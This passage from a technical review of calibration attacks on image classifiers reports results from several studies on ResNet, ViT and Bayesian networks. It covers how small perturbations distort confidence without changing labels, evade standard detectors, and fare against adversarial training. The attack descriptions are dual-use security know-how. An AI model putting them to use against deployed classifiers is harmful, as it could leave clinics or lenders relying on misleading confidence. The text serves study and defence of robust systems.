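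These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was 0.881. The limits come from the formulas in the previous section.

| Attack | ECE | Limit on ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.871 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.991 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.991 | 0.514 |

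(The overconfidence result is slightly above its limit, by the equivalent of two or three of the 500 images.)

Binning doesn't explain these increases. Obadinma and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, which uses no bins, and it rose from 0.035 to 0.497 under the maximum miscalibration attack. To compute this error, they sort the predictions by confidence, keep running totals of confidence and correctness, and divide the largest gap between the two totals by the number of predictions.

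The strongest attack still fell well short of 0.991. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of rounds, but their results suggest another cause. ECE had nearly levelled off after about 500 rounds, and running the attack for 5,000 rounds raised it little further. A larger $\epsilon$ also made little difference to the underconfidence attack.

The choice of $M$ probably matters more. Dang and colleagues objected that making the two largest probabilities equal can still leave the confidence at about 0.5. An attack that moved confidence to 0.5 on every correct prediction and to 1 on every wrong one would produce an ECE of about 0.56, close to the measured 0.606. They propose aiming for a uniform distribution, which might bring an image classifier's ECE closer to the limit. However, making the probabilities of a hundred classes nearly equal with a small perturbation may be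 much harder than making two equal.

The overconfidence attack could be very harmful in selective prediction, even though its ECE is comparatively low at 0.124. Because the average confidence is 0.996, no more than about 2% of predictions can have a confidence below 0.8. But 11.9% of predictions are wrong, so if a clinic sent only predictions below 0.8 to a doctor, at least four-fifths of the wrong diagnoses would go unreviewed.

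On some networks, this attack improved the ECE. A Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had an accuracy of 0.935 on CIFAR-100 but an average confidence of 0.882. The attack raised its average confidence to 0.974, which reduced its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. ECE also fell for the ViTs on two other datasets and for ResNet-50 on one of them. An operator who tracked only ECE would have seen an improvement, even though the attack raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

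Obadinma and colleagues also found that calibration attacks distorted calibration more than the original Square Attack, which changes labels, at every number of rounds they compared. A label attack can stop once the label changes, when the model usually has only moderate confidence in the new label, whereas an overconfidence attack keeps raising the model's confidence in a wrong prediction towards 1.

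### Why confidence falls more easily than it rises

An accurate classifier's confidence has more room to fall (up to 0.871) than to rise (up to 0.119). Lowering confidence by a given amount also takes less effort than raising it by the same amount.

Obadinma and colleagues selected images that the classifier labeled with a confidence of about 0.8 or 0.9 and counted the queries needed to raise or lower that confidence by 0.1. The table gives the average number of queries for CIFAR-100.

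| Starting confidence | Change | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Down by 0.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 | Up by 0.1 | 9.8 | 55.8 |
| 0.9 | Down by 0.1 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | Up by 0.1 | 36.5 | 883.7 |

Softmax explains part of the difference. In the two-class case, lowering confidence from 0.8 to 0.7 takes a change of 0.54 in the logit margin, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 0.81, 1.5 times as much. The ratio of queries for ResNet-50 is also about 1.5. Starting from 0.9, lowering confidence to 0.8 takes a change of 0.81, while raising it to 0.99 takes 2.4. Finite logits cannot produce a confidence of exactly 1.

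For the ViT, though, raising confidence from 0.8 took over six times as many queries as lowering it, so the shape of softmax can't fully explain the difference. Random changes to an image may be more likely to weaken the evidence for a class than to strengthen it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Calibration attacks on ImageNet

Emde and colleagues tested their four variants on a ResNet50 for ImageNet and a smaller residual network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured calibration error using bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of bins of equal width, so their values aren't exactly comparable with those of Obadinma and colleagues. The table gives the error in percent.

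| Attack | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | ImageNet, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | ImageNet, $\epsilon = 3/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Lower the predicted label's probability | 11.87 | 25.17 | 27.84 |
| Raise the predicted label's probability | 5.19 | 23.72 | 23.73 |
| Lower the true label's probability | 18.79 | 47.23 | 46.92 |
| Raise the true label's probability | 2.49 | 1.06 | 10.62 |

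On ImageNet, the most harmful variant, which tends to lower confidence in right predictions and raise it in wrong ones, increased the error from 3.70% to 47.23% with a perturbation of 2/255. Increasing $\epsilon$ to 3/255 did not raise the error further, which suggests that perturbation size was no longer limiting the attack.

Raising all confidence did almost as much harm on ImageNet as lowering it, unlike in the CIFAR-100 experiments, probably because of a difference in accuracy. If this ResNet50 is right about 76% of the time, like the one Galil and El-Yaniv attacked, pushing every confidence to 1 gives a calibration error of about 24%, very close to the measured 23.72%. Doing the same to a network with 88% accuracy can't produce an error above 12%.

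Lowering all confidence could in principle have produced an error of about 76% on such a network, but it produced only 25.17%. The search method may partly explain the gap. Emde and colleagues stop as soon as the next step would change the label, so large steps can end the search well before the two largest probabilities are equal. An attacker might therefore be able to cause a larger error.

The last variant usually helps the model, since it raises confidence in correct predictions and lowers it in wrong ones. It reduced calibration error on ImageNet to 1.06% at 2/255 but increased it to 10.62% at 3/255. The ranking of predictions by confidence may well have improved in both cases. As the earlier example of ten predictions showed, scores can separate correct predictions from wrong ones perfectly and still have a substantial calibration error.

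### Other networks and smaller perturbations

The damage occurs in more than one network design. Obadinma and colleagues repeated their experiments on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. The table gives the ECE before and after the maximum miscalibration attack.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | ViT accuracy | ViT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
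| CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 to 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.064 to 0.616 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 to 0.397 | 0.961 | 0.137 to 0.415 |
| GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.019 to 0.419 | 0.947 | 0.040 to 0.519 |

The ViT ended up with the higher ECE on all three datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101. Swin-Large, a later transformer, did somewhat better on CIFAR-100, where its ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.461.

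Larger networks were not consistently better protected. On CIFAR-100, the same attack raised the ECE to 0.531 for ResNet-18, 0.606 for ResNet-50 and 0.539 for ResNet-152. It raised the ECE to 0.616 for the base ViT and 0.531 for the large one. The average number of queries the attack needed rose only modestly with size, from 53 for ResNet-18 to 81 for ResNet-152 and from 105 for the base ViT to 122 for the large one.

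Obadinma and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had far fewer examples than others. Networks trained on the more unequal versions were less accurate and became more miscalibrated under attack.

The limit of 0.05 in these experiments is fairly generous, but the researchers also tried values down to 0.005 and found strong effects at low levels of noise. ECE rose sharply as $\epsilon$ increased, then soon levelled off. Attacks with an $L_2$ limit of 5.0 followed a similar pattern but did less harm than the $L_\infty$ attacks with a limit of 0.05. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.05 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 19, so the $L_2$ limit allowed a much smaller overall change.

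### What an attacker needs to know

Access to the network's weights helped ACE a great deal, but it didn't consistently help Obadinma and colleagues. On ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, the white-box version of their maximum miscalibration attack, which they built on PGD, reached an ECE of only 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the black-box version. They explain that the steps that would change confidence most are also the most likely to change the label, so the attack can't use them. On Caltech-101, the white-box underconfidence attack was slightly stronger than the black-box one. A white-box attacker can also run the black-box search, so the 0.187 ECE reflects a weak method, not the value of knowing the weights.

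An attacker with no access to the scores can prepare perturbations on a different network. Obadinma and colleagues ran underconfidence attacks against the ViT and then tested the perturbed images on ResNet-50. The query-only attack had raised the ViT's ECE to 0.572, but it raised ResNet-50's only from 0.051 to 0.104. The PGD version raised the ViT's ECE less, to 0.277, but ResNet-50's more, to 0.196. Such an attacker cannot be sure that the second network's labels stay the same, because the attack checks labels only on the first. ACE's black-box attacker avoids this problem by taking perturbation directions from other networks and checking labels on the target.

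True labels are harder to obtain. Both ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack require the attacker to know which predictions are wrong, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this makes large-scale attacks difficult. They suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. These predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose the attacker in the ten-prediction example mistakes one of the eight right predictions for a wrong one and leaves its confidence at 0.9, but otherwise swaps the scores as before. The ECE is then 0.59 instead of 0.66, and AUROC is 0.06 instead of 0.

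How much an attacker gains from knowing the true labels depends on the classifier and the attacker's aim. On CIFAR-100, where 88% of ResNet-50's predictions were right, lowering confidence on every prediction produced an ECE of 0.540, close to the 0.606 from the attack that used the true labels. On ImageNet, lowering the predicted label's probability gave an error of 25.17%, compared with 47.23% for lowering the true label's. To systematically give wrong predictions higher confidence than right ones, an attacker needs at least a good guess at which predictions are wrong.

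Some attackers don't need to know which predictions are wrong. The lender's rival could raise the model's confidence whenever it predicts repayment and lower it whenever it predicts default. The lender would then approve more of the applicants wrongly predicted to repay.

### Whether anyone would notice

Obadinma and colleagues derived their calibration attacks from label attacks, and standard detectors of adversarial inputs generally performed worse on the calibration attacks than on those label attacks. Heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to ResNet-50's decisions looked the same or nearly the same before and after the calibration attacks.

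An operator who regularly compares confidence with outcomes is more likely to notice the distortion, provided the true outcomes become known in time. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this monitoring. In safety-critical work, a sudden rise in calibration error may lead the operator to withdraw the model during an investigation. An attacker could therefore distort the model's calibration to get the operator to shut it down, without changing any label.

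## Does adversarial training protect confidence as well as labels?

Adversarial training partly protects confidence. It reduces how far a small perturbation can move a network's confidence, and in one ImageNet experiment it cut the worst calibration error under attack to less than a third. But adversarially trained networks are often badly calibrated even without an attack, and some training methods that make labels more robust also make confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

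### Reasons to expect protection

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label throughout a small region around each training image. The easiest way to do this is to make the logits change slowly within the region, which also limits how far the confidence can move. A defence against label attacks should therefore hinder confidence attacks too.

Two studies support the idea. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin et al., 2021) found that inputs whose labels an attacker could easily change were also more likely to have badly calibrated predictions. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski et al., 2022) found that adversarially trained networks were less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on unperturbed images.

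Neither finding shows that making a label more robust makes its confidence more reliable. Inputs that are easy to attack tend to lie near a decision boundary, where networks also make more mistakes. Suppose a network is right on 90% of its hard-to-attack images with an average confidence of 0.95, and on 60% of its easy-to-attack images with an average confidence of 0.8. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.05 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. If training made the labels in the second group harder to change without affecting which predictions were correct or their confidence scores, the gap would still be 0.2. Conversely, temperature scaling can repair calibration without making any label harder to attack.

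The comparison between networks has a different weakness, because reducing overconfidence improves calibration only until confidence matches accuracy. A network that is right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 0.65 is underconfident, and its calibration error is at least 0.2. Adversarially trained networks often seem to be underconfident.

### Less damage from a worse starting point

After testing networks with ordinary training, Emde and colleagues ran their four confidence attacks on adversarially trained versions of the same networks. The table gives calibration error in percent, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

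| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the predicted label's probability | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted label's probability | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lower the true label's probability | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
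| Raise the true label's probability | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training helps a great deal under attack. The worst attack adds 43.5 percentage points to the ordinary network's error but only 4.5 to the adversarially trained network's. Increasing the limit to 3/255 raises the adversarially trained network's worst error only slightly more, to 14.28%. Without an attack, however, its error is more than twice the ordinary network's.

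The CIFAR-10 results are much less favourable. The adversarially trained network has a calibration error of 20.69% on unperturbed images, which is higher than the ordinary network's under any of the four attacks. Judged on calibration error alone, the ordinary network would be the better choice, even under attack.

The attack that raises all confidence reduces the calibration error of both adversarially trained networks, bringing it down to 0.91% on ImageNet. The networks are therefore almost certainly underconfident, since raising the scores of an overconfident network would normally move them further from its accuracy.

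Underconfidence also changes which attack does the most harm. Against the ordinary networks, the most harmful attack lowers the true label's probability, which tends to raise confidence in wrong predictions. Against an underconfident network, raising some confidence scores partly corrects the error, so lowering them all does more harm. That attack requires only the predicted labels, so an attacker who wants to maximise calibration error no longer gains from knowing which predictions are wrong, at least among these four attacks.

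The same figures give a rough estimate of how far the attacks can move average confidence. If confidence is too low in every bin, or too high in every bin, the calibration error equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On this assumption, the attacks can move the ordinary ImageNet network's average confidence from about 25 points below its accuracy to about 24 points above it, a range of 49 points. For the adversarially trained network, the range is only 13 or 14 points. On CIFAR-10 the ranges are closer, at about 17 points for the ordinary network and 14 for the adversarially trained one. The CIFAR-10 comparison probably understates the benefit of adversarial training, because the search stops when its next step would change the label, and that happens sooner on a network whose labels are easy to change.

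Much of the adversarially trained network's calibration error on unperturbed images may be easy to correct. A temperature below 1 raises every confidence and could bring this error close to zero. If the attacks still moved average confidence by the same amounts, the recalibrated ImageNet network would have an error of about 5% when an attacker lowered its confidence and 8 to 10% when an attacker raised it. Both are far below the ordinary network's 47.23%.

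The amounts would not stay exactly the same, because the temperature also rescales the effect of each perturbation on the logits. If a permitted perturbation can reduce the margin of a two-class prediction from 1 to 0.5, the confidence can fall from 0.73 to 0.62, a drop of 0.11. At $T = 0.5$ the margins double to 2 and 1, and the confidence can fall from 0.88 to 0.73, a drop of 0.15. An underconfident network is therefore stable partly because its logits are small, and recalibration may reduce that stability.

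Obadinma and colleagues found a similar pattern in three CIFAR-100 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. The models' ECEs ranged from 0.137 to 0.190 before the attack and from 0.209 to 0.248 after it. The undefended ResNet-50 had a lower ECE before the attack, 0.052, but it rose to 0.606.

Their own adversarially trained ResNet-50 behaved very differently. It was well calibrated before the attack, with a calibration error of 0.035, but the error rose to 0.431 under attack. Undefended ResNet-50s had errors between 0.397 and 0.606 under the maximum miscalibration attack across their three datasets. Adversarial training therefore does not reliably make confidence hard for an attack to change, so an operator has to test each trained network.

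### One score for two accuracies

The way adversarial training works plausibly explains the underconfidence. In the usual form, the network learns only from perturbed images, on which it is often wrong. The cross-entropy loss rewards probabilities that match how often the network is right on those images. The network is right more often on unperturbed images, but its confidence is still suited to the harder perturbed ones.

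A bound shows how large the problem can become. On any set of predictions, the ECE is at least the difference between accuracy and average confidence, because averaging the gaps over all bins can cancel errors but can't create them. Let $q_c$ be the accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images, $q_a$ the accuracy under attack, and $\bar p$ an average confidence that is the same on both. Then

$$\text{ECE}_c + \text{ECE}_a \;\ge\; |q_c - \bar p| + |q_a - \bar p| \;\ge\; q_c - q_a.$$

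A typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is right on 85% of clean images and 55% of images perturbed by a PGD label attack. If its average confidence is the same on both, its two ECEs add up to at least 0.30, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more. With an average confidence of 0.55, the network could be calibrated under attack, but its ECE on clean images would be at least 0.30; an average confidence of 0.85 would reverse this. An average confidence of 0.70 would give an ECE of at least 0.15 on both. The ECE of 20.69% that Emde and colleagues measured on clean CIFAR-10 images is in the range this reasoning suggests.

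Recalibrating on clean images therefore moves $\bar p$ towards 0.85, which makes the network more overconfident when a label attack succeeds. The skin clinic would see good calibration in its routine checks, but its classifier would be too confident when someone had tampered with the photographs.

A network can avoid the bound by being less confident on attacked images than on clean ones. In this example, its average confidence would have to fall by 0.30 under attack. But adversarial training is meant to stop small perturbations from changing the output much, and some versions penalise any such change directly.

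A confidence attack targets a network's confidence score and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the score should ideally stay the same. The score should ideally fall when a label attack makes a prediction wrong. A network with perfectly stable scores would therefore resist every confidence attack but still be overconfident under label attacks.

### Six training methods and their rankings

Calibration can be repaired after training, at least on one kind of data. A poor ranking of predictions by confidence is harder to repair, and a user who abstains on doubtful predictions needs the confidence scores to identify errors. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares how well the scores identify errors in networks trained with different adversarial methods.

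The researchers trained every network themselves, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a large network (WideResNet-34-10) and a smaller one (PreActResNet-18), four ways of varying the training images, and three random seeds for each combination. The main tests allowed an $L_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 and used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong label attacks that needs no tuning. As a check, they also ran PGD with 20 and 100 steps.

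They tested six existing methods, along with one of their own that aims to protect the ranking:

- AT is the standard method of Madry and colleagues, which trains on perturbed images with their true labels.
- TRADES trains on clean images with their true labels and adds a penalty when the output for a perturbed image differs from the output for the clean one.
- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP also perturb the network's weights during training, which usually improves robust accuracy.
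- IKL-AT resembles TRADES but measures the difference between outputs in another way.
- TRADES-EMFF adds a component that models the network's uncertainty.

Sournac and colleagues use AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, as their main measure of selective prediction. For each cut-off, it counts the wrong predictions that the classifier accepts, as a share of all inputs and not only of the accepted ones. It then averages this share over all cut-offs:

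$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{k}{N} R_k$$

The results are for the large network on CIFAR-10 with the basic form of image variation. Lower values are better, and AUGRC values are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean AUROC | AUROC under AutoAttack | Clean AUGRC | AUGRC under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 2.79 | 12.32 |
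| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.851 | 0.966 | 2.96 | 11.64 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 3.83 | 12.82 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 3.58 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 3.48 | 11.27 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 0.801 | 0.932 | 3.67 | 14.03 |

Four of the five newer methods have higher robust accuracy than AT, but all five have lower AUROC, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. IKL-AT has the largest gain in robust accuracy, at 4.6 percentage points, but its AUROC on clean images is 0.814, compared with 0.868 for AT.

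The evidence of a ranking loss is clearest on clean images, where the six methods have almost the same accuracy. AT and IKL-AT differ in accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but their AURCs are 3.40% and 4.75% respectively, a difference that lower accuracy can't explain.

On CIFAR-100, the accuracies of AT and TRADES are even closer, at 60.6% and 60.8% on clean images and 27.6% and 27.4% under AutoAttack. However, AUROC on clean images is 0.828 for AT and 0.754 for TRADES, and AURC is 16.4% and 20.6%. A user comparing only clean and robust accuracy would see almost no difference between the networks, although AT's confidence is much better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

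### Separating the ranking from the accuracy

Under attack the methods differ in accuracy as well, and AUGRC mixes the two effects. They can be separated exactly for a large test set. Each wrong prediction adds to AUGRC in proportion to the number of inputs ranked below it, and those inputs are either other wrong predictions or right ones. With accuracy $q$ and AUROC $A$, this gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2}_{\text{from the errors}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(1-A)}_{\text{from the ranking}}.$$

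The part from the errors would remain even if the ranking were perfect, since a user who accepts enough predictions will eventually accept the wrong ones too. The other part is zero when every right prediction ranks above every wrong one. The formula reproduces the published AUGRC values, and the next table splits them for AT and IKL-AT on CIFAR-10, again multiplied by 100. (The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

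| Network and images | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC | From the errors | From the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, clean | AT | 85.1% | 0.868 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| | IKL-AT | 85.0% | 0.814 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Large, AutoAttack | AT | 51.6% | 0.975 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| | IKL-AT | 56.2% | 0.932 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Large, 20-step PGD | AT | 54.7% | 0.777 | 15.8 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
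| | IKL-AT | 59.6% | 0.776 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Small, AutoAttack | AT | 48.1% | 0.961 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| | IKL-AT | 50.9% | 0.901 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 2.5 |

For the large network under AutoAttack, IKL-AT's worse ranking worsens AUGRC by about one point, but its higher accuracy improves it by about two, so it is the better selective classifier under this attack. With the basic image variation, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP have the best AUGRC under attack of the six existing methods, but they are weak in AUROC. Sournac and colleagues write that the two are comparatively weak in AUGRC in this setting, which their own results don't support.

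For the small network, IKL-AT's worse ranking of predictions by confidence cancels its whole gain in accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 2.8 percentage points higher than AT's, but its AUGRC is very slightly worse. When training instead varies the images by blanking out patches, IKL-AT's robust accuracy is 1.2 points higher than AT's, but its AUGRC is 15.53, compared with 14.12 for AT. In that case, a leaderboard of robust accuracy would rank IKL-AT higher, although it is clearly worse for a user who wants to abstain on doubtful cases.

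TRADES-EMFF has by far the highest AUGRC under AutoAttack of the six methods in the table, mostly because its accuracy is low. Its ranking errors add 1.7 points, the same as IKL-AT's, so the high AUGRC is not good evidence that its model of uncertainty fails.

Averaged over the four forms of image variation, and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT has an accuracy of 69.90% and an AUGRC of 8.00, compared with 68.05% and 7.85 for AT. The AUGRC hardly changes because the higher accuracy nearly offsets a drop in average AUROC from 0.909 to 0.852.

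A trade-off isn't inevitable, however. TRADES-AWP improves on AT in both average accuracy (70.29%) and average AUGRC (7.68). On CIFAR-100, with the large network and basic variation, IKL-AT has a better AUGRC than AT on clean images (10.47 against 11.90) and under AutoAttack (24.57 against 26.64). Its AUROC is slightly lower than AT's in both cases.

### How much depends on the attack

AT's AUROC is 0.975 under AutoAttack, higher than its 0.868 on clean images. This surprising increase is probably due to how AutoAttack works. In its usual form, it returns an image unchanged unless it finds a perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. Predictions that stay correct therefore keep their original confidence, which tends to be high. Many of the wrong predictions come from images that were already close to a decision boundary.

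PGD perturbs every image, including those whose labels it fails to change, so it also lowers confidence in correct predictions. Under 20-step PGD, AT's AUROC falls to 0.777. IKL-AT's is 0.776, and all six existing methods lie between about 0.765 and 0.782. AT loses the clear advantage in ranking that it has on clean images and under AutoAttack.

An evaluation that used only AutoAttack would therefore overstate how reliable confidence is under attack. AutoAttack is designed to test whether any permitted perturbation can change a label, not to make the remaining scores less informative. No attack in the benchmark targets confidence while keeping labels fixed, so even the PGD figures don't show how much such an attack could damage the ranking.

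A network with a high AUROC can also make errors among its most confident predictions, where they matter most to a cautious user. For networks trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, Sournac and colleagues calculated the share of inputs a classifier could answer under AutoAttack with an error rate of at most 5%. The share was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. With the same accuracy and a perfect confidence ranking, each could have answered more than half. Sournac and colleagues conclude that confidence under attack no longer separates right predictions from wrong ones. That conclusion is too strong for networks with an AUROC above 0.9, but some of the errors are among the networks' most confident predictions, so rejecting doubtful cases won't remove them.

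Some adversarial training methods in the benchmark produce worse rankings than others, but the benchmark has no network with ordinary training, so it can't show whether adversarial training itself improves or harms the ranking. The comparisons between methods aren't perfectly controlled either. For example, IKL-AT used a higher initial learning rate than AT and lowered it on a different schedule, so those settings, rather than the loss, could explain some of the difference in ranking.

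### Why the training loss allows a poor ranking

The cross-entropy loss in standard adversarial training partly accounts for confidence. If the network can't classify a perturbed image correctly, it can still reduce its loss by shifting probability from the wrong label to the true one. But the total loss is an average over separate images and doesn't compare correct predictions with incorrect ones. It can therefore fall even as confidence becomes worse at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones.

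Suppose two versions of a two-class network each classify four perturbed images, three of them correctly.

| | Confidence in the three right predictions | Confidence in the wrong prediction | Average loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Version B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Version B has the lower training loss, because near-certainty on two images lowers the loss by more than the confident error raises it. A user who wanted to reject the single most doubtful prediction would prefer version A, because in version B they would reject a right answer and keep the wrong one.

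TRADES gives the ranking less support than AT does when an attack succeeds. Its loss for one image is

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \, \text{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler term measures how much the perturbation changes the output and $\beta$ sets its weight, which was 6 in the benchmark. The true label $y$ appears only with the clean image. If the network is wrong about the clean image with a confidence of 0.9, and is wrong in exactly the same way about the perturbed one, the second term is zero. The first term still penalises the error, but nothing in the loss asks for lower confidence under attack.

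More precisely, Sournac and colleagues say a selective classifier should keep accepting a prediction when a perturbation leaves the label right, and become less certain when a perturbation makes the label wrong. Penalizing every change in the output helps with the first aim, but it also discourages the classifier from becoming less certain when the label is wrong.

Their results are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with the large network, AT and AT-AWP, which use the true label with perturbed images, have a higher clean AUROC than all four methods with a consistency penalty, for each of the four forms of image variation. With basic variation, AT and AT-AWP score 0.85 to 0.87, while the other four methods score 0.80 to 0.81. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-100, where IKL-AT comes close to AT-AWP and sometimes beats it. No experiment in the benchmark changes only this part of the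 loss in the existing methods, so the cause remains uncertain.

### An attack on entropy

An attacker can also target the spread of the probabilities. Entropy measures this spread, from zero when one class has all the probability to its maximum when all classes are equally likely. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tested a version of PGD that makes a network's predictions look uncertain by maximising their entropy. This attack can also change the label, so it doesn't target confidence alone.

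The attacks targeted two Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Both classified handwritten digits from MNIST. One was trained normally, and the other was trained on equal numbers of clean images and images perturbed in a single step. The researchers measured accuracy and negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log f_y(x)$ for the true label $y$, which is large when a network assigns the true label very little probability. The perturbations had an $L_2$ norm of at most 2.

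| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Negative log-likelihood, ordinary training | Negative log-likelihood, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.82 |
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 3.24 |
| One-step PGD | 0.32 | 0.44 | 6.95 | 7.68 |
| 50-step PGD | 0.06 | 0.14 | 16.33 | 14.90 |
| PGD followed by entropy steps | 0.53 | 0.60 | 3.02 | 5.54 |

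Under the entropy attack, the adversarially trained network does worse than the undefended one on both measures, but most of that difference existed before the attack. Its negative log-likelihood is already 2.70 higher on clean images, and the attack adds 0.42 to it, compared with 0.29 for the undefended network. The results mainly show that this adversarially trained network had poor probabilities from the start and that its training gave no visible protection against a rise in entropy.

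The results under one-step PGD show more directly that adversarial training can make labels more robust while making probabilities worse. It raises accuracy on the digits from 32% to 44%, but it also raises the negative log-likelihood. The same happens when PGD steps are followed by entropy steps.

This network also differs from the underconfident image classifiers that Emde and colleagues tested, because it nearly rules out the right answer when it makes a mistake. It misclassifies 13% of clean digits. If its correct predictions contributed little to the loss, each wrong one contributed about 22 on average, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a billion for the true digit. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always produce cautious networks.

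The experiment is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. The trained network's accuracy on clean MNIST digits is 87%, which is very low, and it falls to 14% under 50-step PGD, so the training barely achieved its usual aim of keeping labels correct under attack. Adversarial training did help when Arce and colleagues ran the same comparison on two regression tasks, in which a network predicts a number and states its uncertainty. On wine-quality data, the entropy attack raised the undefended network's negative log-likelihood from 1.16 to 185, but the adversarially trained network's only from 1.15 to 20.

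## Do ensembles, Bayesian networks and other uncertainty methods hold up better?

Adversarial training changes how a network learns, but the network's confidence still comes from a single softmax output. Other methods compare the outputs of several networks or train an extra output to estimate uncertainty. Some of these methods limit the damage from an attack, and large ensembles limit it more than small ones. But attackers have badly distorted the scores of all five main methods.

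### Five ways to score uncertainty

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a badly written digit may be as likely to be a 1 as a 7, however much the model has learned. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance about a kind of image missing from its training data. If two networks both give two classes a probability of 0.5, the variance between their predictions is 0, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives the second class a probability of 1, the average is still 0.5 for each class, but the variance is 0.25. The variance between networks can therefore serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

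A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random weights. The ensemble averages their probabilities for each class, and its confidence is the highest of these averages. The networks have different decision boundaries, so a perturbation that lowers one network's confidence may hardly affect another's. An attacker therefore has to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

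Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time. It runs each input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the predicted probabilities. The uncertainty score is usually the entropy of the averaged probabilities or the variance of the probabilities across runs. An attacker can't know which units will be off, so the perturbation has to work on many random versions of the network.

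A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights $\theta$, which training updates in the light of the data $D$. To make a prediction, the network averages over this distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The integral is intractable for a neural network, so practitioners approximate it. Common approximations include ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the weights, is another option. Weight settings that agree on the training data may disagree about an unusual input, so a perturbation that makes an image unusual should raise uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) cites studies suggesting that Bayesian methods might resist attacks for similar reasons, and a later study that found no guarantee that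 they do.

A Dirichlet model, some versions of which are called evidential, needs only one pass. It outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers define a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The average probability of class $k$ is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j.$$

Each $\alpha_k$ works like a count of the examples of class $k$ that support the prediction. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give probabilities of 0.5, but the second pair represents much more evidence. An adversarial image unlike anything in the training data should produce a small total, $\alpha_0$, making it detectable.

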